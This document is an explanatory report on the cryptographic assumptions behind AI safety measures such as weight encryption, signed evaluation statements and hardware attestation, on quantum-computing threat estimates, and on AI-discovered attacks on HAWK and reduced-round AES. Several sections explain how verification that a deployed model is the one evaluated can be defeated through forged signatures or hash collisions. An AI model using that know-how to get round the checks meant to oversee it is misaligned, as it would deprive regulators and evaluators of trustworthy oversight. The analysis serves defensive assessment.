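# Cryptographic assumptions behind AI safety measures, and what happens if they fail

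## What a cryptographic assumption is and how to find the ones a safety measure rests on

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep information secret, show where it came from and reveal whether anyone has altered it. Many AI safety measures depend on it. Encryption protects a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, from theft. Digital signatures link a model file to the company that released it. Inspectors hope to use signed statements from chips to check what a data centre is running, and publishers attach signed labels to pictures so that viewers can tell photographs from synthetic images.

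Nearly all of these rest on a cryptographic assumption, the unproved belief that a certain mathematical problem takes more computation than any attacker can manage. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, while recovering the primes from their product takes, as far as anyone knows, longer than any attacker can wait, but nobody has proved that it must. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) explains that people only suspect such problems are hard, and that somebody could find a fast method tomorrow. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that tests of their unreleased models had shown certain cryptographic methods used for internet security to be weaker than people believed. The flaws are mathematical, so they existed before anyone noticed them. The companies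 did not name the algorithms.

### The four building blocks

A symmetric cipher encrypts and decrypts data with the same secret key. The standard one is AES, which scrambles data through repeated rounds of mixing and takes keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Its security rests on the assumption that nobody can recover the key much faster than by trying every possible one, rather than on the difficulty of a famous problem in number theory.

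A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is a sentence or a terabyte of model weights. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft guideline for NIST, the US standards institute, sets out two properties that a hash function must have. It must be infeasible to find an input that produces a given fingerprint (preimage resistance), and infeasible to find any two inputs with the same fingerprint (collision resistance). Collision resistance is easier to defeat because the attacker can choose both inputs.

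Key exchange lets two parties who have never met agree on the secret key a cipher needs, even if someone is listening. The most widely used classical method is X25519, which works on an elliptic curve called Curve25519. The curve comes with a fixed public point *G* and a rule for adding points together. One party picks a secret number *a* and sends *aG*, the point added to itself *a* times; the other picks *b* and sends *bG*. Each then multiplies the point it received by its own secret number, and both reach the same point, *abG*, from which they derive a key. An eavesdropper sees *aG* and *bG*, and the obvious way to find the key is to compute *a* from *aG*. This is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and the exchange is secure only if the problem is hard.

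The post-quantum replacement is ML-KEM, a key-encapsulation mechanism. NIST's *Recommendations for Key-Encapsulation Mechanisms* defines that as a set of algorithms that two parties can use, under certain conditions, to securely establish a shared secret key over a public channel. The sender uses the receiver's public key to produce a secret and an encrypted version of it, which only the receiver's private key can decrypt. ML-KEM's security depends on the difficulty of a problem called Module-LWE ("learning with errors"), in which an attacker must find the hidden solution to a system of linear equations whose answers are all slightly off. School algebra would be enough if the answers were exact, but nobody knows an efficient way to solve the system with the errors. "Module" refers to a repeating algebraic pattern that makes ML-KEM fast but might also help attackers. Ryan (2026) noted in *Answering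 your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, as do Signal and iMessage.

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can make and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Most signatures today use RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring, or one of two elliptic-curve schemes, ECDSA (usually on the curve P-256) or Ed25519 (on Curve25519). The main post-quantum signature, ML-DSA, depends on Module-LWE, as ML-KEM does. Ryan found ML-DSA in far fewer protocols than ML-KEM, though some systems have begun to sign software and certificates with it. NIST has also approved SLH-DSA, whose security depends only on hash functions.

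Real systems combine several of these blocks, and an attacker needs to defeat only one of them. When a company sends model weights to a data centre, the sending machine checks a signature to verify the receiver's identity, runs a key exchange, and encrypts the file with AES using the resulting key.

### What a security level means

Cryptographers state the strength of an algorithm in bits. A strength of *s* bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^*s* operations. The usual minimum for new systems is 128 bits, or roughly 3.4 × 10^38 operations. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need eleven trillion years to try them all, and a million such machines would need eleven million years. Each bit lost halves the work. At 112 bits, the million machines would finish in about 165 years. At 80 bits, a single machine would finish in two weeks. NIST no longer approves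 80-bit strength for protecting new data.

A key's length often differs from its security level. P-256 has 256-bit keys but a listed level of 128 bits, because the best published general attack takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys. SHA-256 offers 128 bits of security against collisions for a similar reason. RSA needs much longer keys to reach the same level, because mathematicians have found factoring methods much better than trial and error. Barker and Barker list a 2,048-bit RSA key at 112 bits, a 3,072-bit key at 128, and a 7,680-bit key at 192.

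These levels describe the best published attack, so they can fall suddenly. NIST's draft of December 2025 put 256-bit elliptic curves at 128 bits. A year later the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued an advisory on cryptography, and the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from its wording that those curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The advisory itself does not say this. If he is right, NIST's figure was already wrong when it was published, because the curves have not changed since then.

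Quantum computers complicate the scale because they speed up attacks on some problems enormously and on others only modestly. NIST therefore grades post-quantum algorithms by comparing them with AES and hash functions. Breaking a category 1 algorithm must be at least as hard as finding a 128-bit AES key. Categories 3 and 5 use 192-bit and 256-bit AES keys, and categories 2 and 4 use hash functions. ML-KEM-768, the middle version of ML-KEM, is in category 3. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography do not reach category 1 at any key size.

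When algorithms are used together, the combination is only as secure as the weakest one. Barker and Barker give the example of a 256-bit AES key stored under 128-bit AES encryption. The key then has only 128 bits of protection, even though it is still used with the stronger cipher. Similarly, a signature made with ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of ML-DSA, provides at most 128 bits of security if it signs a SHA-256 hash. A buyer can therefore learn little from a vendor's claim of "256-bit encryption" without knowing how the key was made, sent and stored.

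### Theoretical attacks, practical attacks and faulty implementations

A reported "break" can mean very different things. A theoretical attack takes fewer operations than expected but may still take far too many to run. Anthropic's quantum attack on lattice problems, which became public at the end of November 2026, is an extreme case. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The result is asymptotic, meaning that it describes how the number of operations grows as one dimension of the problem, the degree, becomes very large, while ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix the degree at 256. Such results still deserve attention because later researchers improve them. The group expects improvements to this attack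 soon, but it is not known whether they will make the real standards easier to break.

An attack is practical if somebody can afford it, and it matters who. US agencies said the December discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread" threat. Valsorda suggested that this phrase could describe an attack so expensive that few organisations could run it. That would reassure an AI developer much less than an online shop, because the intelligence services that could afford such an attack are also the most likely to steal model weights.

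An implementation can fail even when the mathematics is sound. A program may leak information about its key, for instance through the time it takes to compute, or generate the key from a poor source of random numbers. Barker and Barker observe that people often ignore the rules for making and handling keys, so the real protection falls below the listed level. Theft of the key has the same effect as a perfect break. A vendor can patch a leaky program and an owner can replace a stolen key, but a broken algorithm fails at once in every product that uses it, and each product must switch to another algorithm. Ryan, writing about the lattice result, judged that rushing to change keys and settings carried a greater risk of exposing data than leaving them in place.

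### Why a proof only moves the doubt

Designers of safety measures often advertise "provable security". The proof is usually a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break the system could, with a little extra work, also solve some problem *A*. If *A* is hard, the system is secure. But even a flawless reduction doesn't show that *A* is hard, which is why Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, called such proofs "ultimately only as good as the assumptions they are based on". Reductions are still useful because they rule out whole classes of design mistakes and let cryptanalysts concentrate on a few problems instead of thousands of separate products.

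Some writing on AI safety overlooks that cryptographic guarantees depend on unproven assumptions. *Governable AI* (2025) proposes a way to control even extremely capable systems that relies on the hardness of factoring, discrete logarithms and elliptic curve problems. It correctly argues that cryptographic guarantees hold however intelligent the adversary is, provided that the assumptions remain valid and the keys stay secret. It then concludes that an infinitely intelligent AI could break a cryptographic system only by trying every key. This does not follow, because a more intelligent adversary might find a shortcut that everyone else has missed, and the claim that no such shortcut exists is itself the unproven assumption.

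*MAGIQ* (2026), a design for governing groups of AI agents, is more useful to an assessor because it lists its assumptions in one place. It assumes that the cryptographic algorithms deliver their stated properties and that the certificate authority, which vouches for who owns which public key, makes no mistakes. It also assumes that honest parties protect their keys and have good randomness, that clocks agree, and that trusted hardware protects the signing software. Most of these assumptions are not mathematical, and an attacker may prefer to target those first.

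When no proof supports an assumption, the evidence for it is a record of failed attacks. Anthropic says in its statement that systems earn trust "by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work in cryptography, argued in the same week that stress-testing makes the field stronger (Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). The lattice standards have a shorter record than RSA. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the agency's urgency because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. But years are a poor measure of the record once machines do the attacking, and an old problem that few people have studied hard may be less safe than its age suggests. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, had warned in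 September that AI-powered mathematics might break public-key encryption, whose assumptions he considered shaky.

### Questions to ask of any measure

An assessor can find the assumptions under a safety measure by identifying what the measure claims and then working down to what each claim rests on. One measure often makes several claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes tests in which an inspector examines a model inside protected hardware without getting free access to its weights, and a signature confirms that the results came from the approved program. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The secrecy of the weights and the origin of the results are separate claims that rest on different algorithms, so one can fail while the other holds, and neither shows whether the test was a good one.

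*Which algorithm supports the claim?* The answer has to include the size or version, since "elliptic curves" covers both P-256 and P-384, which may now differ greatly in safety. Some designers list their algorithms. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for running safety benchmarks inside secure enclaves, specifies a prototype that uses SHA, Curve25519 and AES, and notes that real deployments may choose post-quantum alternatives.

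The next question is *who holds the key*. A signature shows only that someone used a private key. If a certificate authority's key leaks, the thief can issue false certificates in anyone's name. To recover, every user of the system must install a new root of trust, the key on which all later checks depend. Barker and Barker call an undetected compromise the worst form. A further worry for AI safety is that the key holder is sometimes the company that the measure is supposed to check.

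How long a cryptographic assumption must hold depends on whether it protects a secret or a signature. An adversary can record encrypted weights today and read them when the cipher or key exchange fails, so the encryption must hold until the data is no longer useful. A forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts that algorithm. Old signatures can remain trustworthy after a break if other evidence shows that they were made before it. In Barker and Barker's example, a recipient who has held a signed message since day 1 may still trust it after the key leaks on day 15. The trust then comes from the recipient's custody of the message, and the signature adds little.

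*Can the owner change the algorithm in place?* The ability to do this is called crypto-agility, and software usually has more of it than hardware. EFF, the digital-rights group, expects devices with hard-coded certificates to be the last to switch to new algorithms, just as cash-register systems were among the last to stop using the old hash function SHA-1. Barker and Barker recommend that government buyers either choose algorithms that will last as long as the system or make sure they can easily update the algorithms.

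The final question is *what still protects the system if the algorithm fails?* Sometimes there is a second algorithm from another mathematical family, so an attacker must break both. The Cryptography Incident Review Group encourages such hybrids. Guards, locked rooms, access limits and independent records can also still protect the system if the algorithm is broken. If there is no other protection, the whole measure depends on one assumption.

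### The four break cases

Four hypothetical failures cover the possibilities that matter most at the end of 2026. Each later section on a safety measure ends by describing how these failures would affect that measure.

The first is a large quantum computer, which could use Shor's algorithm to solve both factoring and discrete logarithms. That would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every practical key size. Symmetric ciphers with long keys would remain secure, because Grover's algorithm gives only a limited advantage against them. EFF points out that the problem is how people obtain the cipher keys and how they authenticate software.

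The second is an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. It would break P-256 and Curve25519 but not RSA or P-384, at least for a while. The damage would be narrower than in the quantum case but could come with less warning, because nobody needs to build a new kind of machine first. Valsorda regards RSA and P-384 only as stopgaps, since attacks tend to improve.

The third is a break of the lattice standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The more systems migrate to lattices alone, the more would fail together. The fourth is a weakening of symmetric ciphers or hash functions. This would affect the most systems, because almost every encrypted file depends on a cipher and almost every signature covers a hash. A loss of twenty bits of security would still leave AES-256 far too hard to break, but it would make some collision searches close to feasible for a rich attacker.

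| Algorithm | Used for | Problem believed hard | Listed strength | Fails or weakens under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-256 | Encryption | Finding the key faster than by trial | 256 bits | Symmetric or hash weakening |
| SHA-256 | Fingerprints | Finding two files with one fingerprint | 128 bits | Symmetric or hash weakening |
| X25519, Ed25519, P-256 | Key exchange, signatures | Elliptic-curve discrete logarithm | 128 bits, now in doubt | Quantum computer; 256-bit curve attack |
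| P-384 | Key exchange, signatures | The same, on a larger curve | 192 bits | Quantum computer |
| RSA-3072 | Signatures, key exchange | Factoring | 128 bits | Quantum computer |
| ML-KEM-768, ML-DSA-65 | Key exchange; signatures | Module-LWE | Comparable to AES-192 | Lattice break |
| SLH-DSA | Signatures | Defeating a hash function | Comparable to AES-128 up to AES-256 | Symmetric or hash weakening |

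### A worked example: "this is the model that was evaluated"

Suppose an outside evaluator tests a model in March, and in September a regulator wants to know whether the company is still deploying the same one. In March the evaluator computes the SHA-256 fingerprint of the weight file, writes a statement that the model with this fingerprint passed certain tests, and signs the statement with ECDSA on P-256. In September the regulator computes the fingerprint of the deployed file, compares it with the one in the statement, and checks the signature against the evaluator's public key. To know that the public key belongs to the evaluator, the regulator relies on a certificate signed by a certificate authority. The authority's key came with the regulator's software, and the regulator trusts it without any further check.

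So the claim rests on a hash function, at least two signatures, two organisations keeping their private keys secure, and one root of trust. Whatever algorithms are used, a matching file on a disk does not prove that the servers answering the public are running that file.

The security a hash provides depends on whom the regulator is guarding against. An outsider who wants to swap in another model must match an existing fingerprint, which takes about 2^256 operations for an ideal 256-bit hash. A dishonest developer can instead prepare two models with the same fingerprint, one harmless and one not, and submit the harmless one for testing. This requires only a collision, which takes about 2^128 operations. Because the evaluation is meant to check the developer, the lower figure is the one to use.

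A quantum computer or an attack on 256-bit curves would let an attacker forge the evaluator's signature on a statement naming any fingerprint. The hash would remain sound, and a regulator who had kept the original statement since March could keep using it. The evaluator could sign again with P-384, RSA or ML-DSA after a curve attack, but would need ML-DSA or another post-quantum scheme after a quantum computer arrived. A lattice break would not affect the statement as first signed, but it would let an attacker forge a version that relied on ML-DSA alone. If it became practical to find collisions in SHA-256, a new signature would not help. Someone would have to compute a new fingerprint of the weights tested in March with a different hash function, which is possible only if the evaluator, or someone else the regulator trusts, kept a copy of those weights.

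## What a quantum computer would break, and when one is expected

A quantum computer works with qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1, known as a superposition, until someone measures them. A measurement returns only one result, so it is misleading to say that the machine tries every answer at once. A quantum algorithm is useful only if it makes the wrong results cancel out. This works extremely well when a problem has a hidden repeating pattern, as the problems behind RSA and elliptic curves do. As far as anyone knows, AES and the standard hash functions have no such pattern, which leaves a plain search, where quantum algorithms work much less well.

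### Shor's algorithm breaks RSA and every elliptic curve

The mathematician Peter Shor published his method in 1994. To factor a number *N*, it takes a smaller number *g* and looks at the remainders when *g*, *g*², *g*³ and so on are divided by *N*. These remainders eventually repeat, and the length of the cycle can be used to find the factors. For *N* = 15 and *g* = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the cycle has length 4. Halfway through the cycle, the remainder is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. With larger numbers, the two neighbours usually aren't factors themselves but share a factor with *N*, which any computer can extract quickly. A random *g* works at least half the time (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*).

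For a 2,048-bit RSA key, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to follow. A quantum computer calculates the remainders for a superposition of exponents and then applies a Fourier transform, the operation that picks out the frequencies in a sound. An ordinary computer can then work out the length of the cycle from the measured result.

The same method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography. A public key is a point *Q* = *mG*, where *G* is a fixed public point and *m* is the private key. The sum *aG* + *bQ* stays the same if *a* increases by *m* and *b* decreases by 1. The private key is therefore the spacing of a repeating pattern, and this argument applies to any curve.

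Longer keys would add little protection against a quantum computer. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take about 1,400 logical (error-corrected) qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, the operations that dominate the run time. A 4,096-bit key would take about 2,700 qubits and 40 billion gates. For elliptic curves, a team led by Google Quantum AI (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*) estimates that an attack would need roughly 4.5 logical qubits per bit of key, which implies about 1,700 for P-384 and 1,200 for a 256-bit curve. Whatever its value as a stopgap against ordinary computers, P-384 would hardly delay a quantum attacker. A quantum computer would probably break both curves before RSA, whose keys are much longer.

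Shor's algorithm does not work on the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the quantum attack on lattices that Anthropic's model Claude found would take far too much computation to use against either standard.

### Grover's algorithm only narrows the margin of AES and hash functions

Grover's algorithm can search 2^*n* possible keys in about 2^(*n*/2) steps, whereas an ordinary computer must try a large share of them. *Operationalising Post Quantum TLS Automated Configuration Profiling and Hybrid PQC Deployment* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that this reduces AES-128 to about 64 bits of security and AES-256 to about 128.

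The attack is harder than those figures suggest. The steps of Grover's algorithm must run one after another, and each includes a full AES encryption on error-corrected qubits. Suppose a step took only 10 microseconds, which is the time Babbush and colleagues allow a machine's control system for a single reaction. The 2^64 steps for AES-128 would still take nearly six million years. Using a million machines would cut the time only a thousandfold, to nearly six thousand years. AES-256 needs 2^64 times as many steps as AES-128.

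Hash functions resist Grover's algorithm for the same reason. Finding an input that matches a given SHA-256 fingerprint would take about 2^128 Grover steps, and Babbush and colleagues do not consider this kind of attack a credible threat. Some quantum methods for finding collisions look much faster on paper, but they need an enormous quantum memory that nobody knows how to build.

### The machine needed has shrunk

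The main estimates use an error rate of about one in a thousand qubit operations, but breaking a key takes tens of millions or even billions of operations in a row without an uncorrected error. Error correction makes this possible by spreading each logical qubit over many physical ones. The same computer can therefore be reported as having 1,200 qubits, counting logical ones, or half a million, counting physical ones.

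A 2009 estimate for breaking RSA-2048 called for 6.5 billion physical qubits running for 410 days. Gidney and Ekerå reduced this to 20 million qubits running for eight hours. They assumed superconducting qubits on a flat grid, each connected only to its nearest neighbours, with an error rate of 0.1% and a round of error correction every microsecond. Under the same assumptions, Gidney's 2025 estimate is 897,864 qubits running for under a week. He rounds the qubit count up to a million to leave some slack. The twentyfold reduction in qubits came entirely from better algorithms and error correction. Gidney streamlined Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher's 2024 method of approximate arithmetic, cutting its Toffoli gates more than a hundredfold. He also stored idle qubits more densely and used a more efficient way to prepare the special states that Toffoli gates consume. He saw no way to reduce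 the qubit count another tenfold without assuming better hardware.

In March 2026, Google's team estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits on the same kind of hardware could break secp256k1, the 256-bit elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses, in 18 to 23 minutes. Half of the work does not depend on the victim's key, so an attacker who did that half in advance would need only 9 to 12 minutes after seeing the key.

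The team withheld its circuits, the detailed instructions for the attack, to avoid helping attackers. It instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders check a claim without learning the secret behind it. The proof shows that the team has a circuit of the stated size that adds points on the curve correctly on most inputs, the step that takes up most of the attack's computation. It does not cover hardware, so the figure of half a million still depends on engineering assumptions. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that about 2,330 logical qubits and 126 billion Toffoli gates are enough to break P-256. That is 1,400 times as many gates as in Google's version with the fewest qubits. This second proof establishes that the attack works on P-256, but not that it needs as few resources as Google's figures suggest.

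Researchers at the company Oratomic, most of them also at Caltech, published a much lower qubit estimate in the same month. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a machine made of single atoms that lasers hold and move around. Because distant atoms can be brought together, the design can use much denser error-correcting codes, with three or four physical qubits for each logical qubit in its memory. Using fewer atoms makes the machine slower. With 11,961 atoms, it would take about 264 days to break a 256-bit elliptic curve. Doing so in 10 days would take around 26,000 atoms and many logical operations running in parallel, and the team calls that estimate preliminary. Breaking RSA-2048 on the smallest machines would take decades. These times assume a round of error correction every millisecond, but a recent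 experiment on a smaller system needed several milliseconds per round. Summaries that mention "10,000 qubits" and "a few days" together combine the size of one design with the speed of another.

An estimate for a third type of hardware appeared in October. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, by Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the French manufacturer Alice & Bob, estimates that a quantum computer would need 22,593 "cat qubits" to factor RSA-2048 in about three days. Cat qubits strongly resist bit-flips, one of the two kinds of quantum error. The estimate assumes that a qubit can go about a hundred years without a bit-flip, far longer than anyone has measured. If a qubit can go only an hour without one, the number needed roughly doubles to 45,000.

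| Estimate | Target | Hardware assumed | Physical qubits | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting, flat grid | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting, flat grid | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | Superconducting, flat grid | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | Neutral atoms | 11,961 | About 264 days |
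| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | Neutral atoms, parallel operations | About 26,000 | About 10 days |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Neutral atoms, parallel operations | About 102,000 | About 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | Cat qubits | About 30,000 | About 1 hour |

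The design in the table that needs the fewest qubits may not be the first one built. Babbush and colleagues discuss another design, called Pinnacle, that would factor RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits. It requires each qubit to connect to ten others, and they judge their own design, a simpler grid with more qubits, to be more feasible. The simpler grid also has difficulties that are easy to miss. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that Gidney's estimate assumes a grid with no defective qubits.

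### The hardware of late 2026

No publicly known machine is close to these sizes. IBM's Nighthawk r2, released in September 2026, has 120 physical qubits and can run about 7,500 operations (Dotson, 2026, *IBM Quantum announces upcoming Nighthawk r3 processor designed to execute 10,000 operations*). IBM plans to link two 520-qubit successors in 2027. Google's attack needs at least 70 million error-corrected Toffoli gates, nearly ten thousand times as many operations as Nighthawk r2 can run.

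Logical qubits are a better measure of progress, although companies use the term loosely. Rojas (2026) reported in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* that a machine completed a 15-minute calculation on 70 of them in autumn 2026. The company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, using a code that detects errors but cannot correct them (Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*). Google's attack needs at least 1,200 logical qubits that stay reliable for the whole run.

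Error correction is improving too. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports a record-low failure rate of 0.0005% on Quantinuum's Helios processor. In December the company reported a computation on Helios that used a universal set of error-corrected operations, while a conventional graphics chip worked out the corrections as it ran (Ur Rehman, 2026, *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*). Any long attack would need that ability. Experimenters have trapped 6,100 neutral atoms at once but have computed with only about 500.

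Babbush and colleagues advise against extrapolating a date from such numbers, because they expect progress to come in jumps as each type of hardware overcomes its last obstacles to scaling. Small demonstrations may not give much warning either, because a machine may break a 256-bit curve soon after one first breaks a 32-bit curve. They would therefore treat a public 32-bit demonstration as a possible sign that the switch to post-quantum algorithms had already failed. There may also be no public demonstration at all. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson warned at the end of 2025 that researchers would at some point stop publishing detailed estimates of attacks, and a few months later Google withheld its circuits.

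### Forecasts range from about 2030 to the 2050s

The earliest dates come from Cloudflare and IBM, which have a stake in the subject because both sell security products, though Cloudflare includes its post-quantum protection at no extra charge. Cloudflare (2026), which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, wrote in April that the March papers had made the likely date much earlier than the usual "2035+". It also reported that the chief technology officer of IBM Quantum Safe could not rule out attacks on high-value targets as early as 2029.

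Surveys of experts suggest a somewhat later date. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) reports that the Global Risk Institute surveyed 47 specialists in 2024, and that their answers implied a 34% chance of a code-breaking machine by 2034. The 2022 survey had put the chance by the same date at 17%. Both surveys predate the estimates from Gidney, Google and Oratomic.

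Other researchers think these dates are too early. *Quantum Horizon*, a June 2026 study of the threat to cryptocurrencies, made a forecast from hardware trends that centred near 2052, while the expert surveys centred on 2038–2040. Its combined forecast gives about a one-in-six chance of such a machine by 2035, nearly 30% by 2040 and about 60% by 2050. The study warns against using the median, which falls between the two peaks, in years that are unlikely under either method. In May 2026, *Operationalising Post Quantum TLS* put the machine ten to thirty years away.

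The hardware model's forecast would be too slow if Babbush and colleagues are right about jumps, and the early dates depend on engineers solving several hard problems in three or four years. An assessor does not have to settle this, because a one-in-six chance by 2035 is already too high for a measure that depends on RSA or elliptic curves, must last ten years and has no other protection. Gidney similarly supported phasing out vulnerable systems from 2030, even though he did not expect a large enough machine by then, because "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

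### Recorded traffic is at risk now, and signatures later

Attackers can record encrypted traffic now and read it once a quantum computer can break the encryption, which is usually called "harvest now, decrypt later". Data therefore needs protection before the machine arrives. *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) defines the deadline for protecting a piece of data as the machine's arrival date minus how long the data must stay secret. Suppose a developer sends an evaluator the results of a biological-weapons test in 2026, and the results must stay secret for ten years. If the machine arrives in 2035, an eavesdropper who recorded the message could read it a year too early. Switching to ML-KEM in 2030 would protect later messages but not the recorded one. In that sense, the physicist Shohini Ghose told Caballar (2026), in *Q-Day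 has already begun*, the day of the break is already "in the past".

A quantum computer's speed limits how much recorded traffic an attacker can read, because modern connections usually create a fresh key each time and the attacker must break each key separately. An atom-based machine that takes 10 days per key could decrypt about 36 connections a year, while Google's design could decrypt more than 20,000. The atom-based machine would be too slow for mass surveillance but fast enough for a spy agency that knew which connection had carried a model's weights.

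The threat to signatures is different, because nobody can forge one with a quantum computer until the computer exists. If that is decades away, replacing signatures today takes effort and brings no benefit. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* makes the same distinction, describing the threat to encryption as "relevant today" and the threat to signatures as a future one. Yet in 2026 the company put authentication, the checking of identities and signatures, first in its migration, which it aims to finish by 2029.

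Google says the switch to new signatures has to be complete before the machine arrives. Cloudflare says much of the work on encryption is already done, with more than 65% of human traffic to Cloudflare using post-quantum encryption by April. Signatures take longer to replace because each system relies on certificates, suppliers and devices that must change too. Cloudflare also argues that forging signatures would do more damage than decrypting old traffic to learn secrets, because an attacker who can forge the signature on a software update can run their own code on every machine that accepts it. Cloudflare infers from Google's priorities that Google is worried about a machine as soon as 2030. Google's post gives no arrival date, only its migration target and the progress in hardware, error correction and attack estimates that led to it.

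The speed of a quantum computer also affects which signatures are most at risk. If the first machines need days or months to break each key, their owners will choose keys that stay in use for years and give access to many systems, such as root certificates and the keys that sign software. A fast machine would give its owner more choice. Cloudflare suggests that such an attacker might forge nothing and only read recorded traffic, since a forgery could reveal that the machine exists. Sophie Schmieg of Google compares this to the breaking of the Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

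## What AI systems have broken or weakened so far

Shor's algorithm can't be used against a real key until a sufficiently powerful quantum computer exists, but a mathematical attack that runs on ordinary computers can be used as soon as it is found. AI models have found several new attacks on cryptographic algorithms since July 2026. None of the published attacks breaks an algorithm in use, but the first two cost only about $100,000 each to find.

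Models were already good at finding programming errors. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, all of them caused by mistakes in the code. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports what researchers found when they used the same model to examine the algorithms themselves.

### HAWK, a candidate signature scheme

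Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find, develop and check an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had already been through two rounds of expert review over two years. NIST called for additional post-quantum signatures in 2022 and advanced nine candidates, including HAWK, to its third round in May 2026. HAWK was the only one of the nine based on lattices, according to The Hacker News (2026).

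The effect is clearest in HAWK-256, the smallest version. Recovering its private key was supposed to take about 2^64 operations and now takes about 2^38, which is 67 million times fewer. Anthropic published code that does this in a few hours on an ordinary computer. But HAWK's designers offered this version only as a target for cryptanalysts. The versions they proposed for real use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, are weaker than advertised but still impractical to attack, because the number of operations the new attack needs also grows exponentially with the size of the key.

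One Anthropic researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattices, supervised the work and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One copy discarded the decisive idea as infeasible, but a second copy exploring the same idea found a way to make it work, which led to the attack.

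Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June and published on 28 July. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the lost security, but small keys were much of HAWK's appeal, and the designers withdrew it from the competition. The newsletter qtonicquantum reported that the withdrawal came 17 hours after publication, but noted that the designers had already had weeks to check the mathematics. SIKE, a candidate in NIST's earlier competition, also failed late, when it turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

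Anthropic found no effect on other lattice schemes, so the result is weak evidence about the security of ML-KEM or ML-DSA. It is stronger evidence of gaps in expert review. The cryptographer Matthew Green observed that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of tools that specialists already had. Reviewers had evidently left some fairly ordinary work undone in two years of public scrutiny, and other algorithms have had less scrutiny than HAWK.

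### AES and other symmetric ciphers

The other July result concerns AES-128, which scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Cryptanalysts routinely study versions with fewer rounds to learn how much security margin the full cipher has. Attacks on seven rounds already existed, and Mythos Preview made the best attack of its type 200 to 800 times faster.

The improved attack is still impossible to carry out. The attacker must first get the victim to encrypt about 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing under one key. A device that encrypted a billion of them every second would need more than a million billion years. The 800-fold speed-up removes slightly less than ten bits of security, and only from the shortened cipher. It does not increase the number of rounds that anyone can attack, so AES-128 keeps its three-round margin.

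The model did almost all of the work. Its first runs ended with the conclusion that nothing easy was left to find in the most studied cipher in existence. A researcher replied that models tend to treat such problems as impossible and need a good deal of prompting. Over the next three days, the researcher sent three more substantive messages, which contained no mathematics and mostly told the model to keep going and not to switch to an easier cipher. The central idea emerged at the end of those three days. The whole effort used about a billion output tokens (word fragments).

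When a vendor reports that an AI model tried and failed to break its product, the failure is good evidence only if the vendor also discloses how long the model ran and how hard people pushed it to find an attack. In the history above, the same model at first found no attack on a cipher, then found a publishable one on the same cipher after the instructions and the amount of computation changed.

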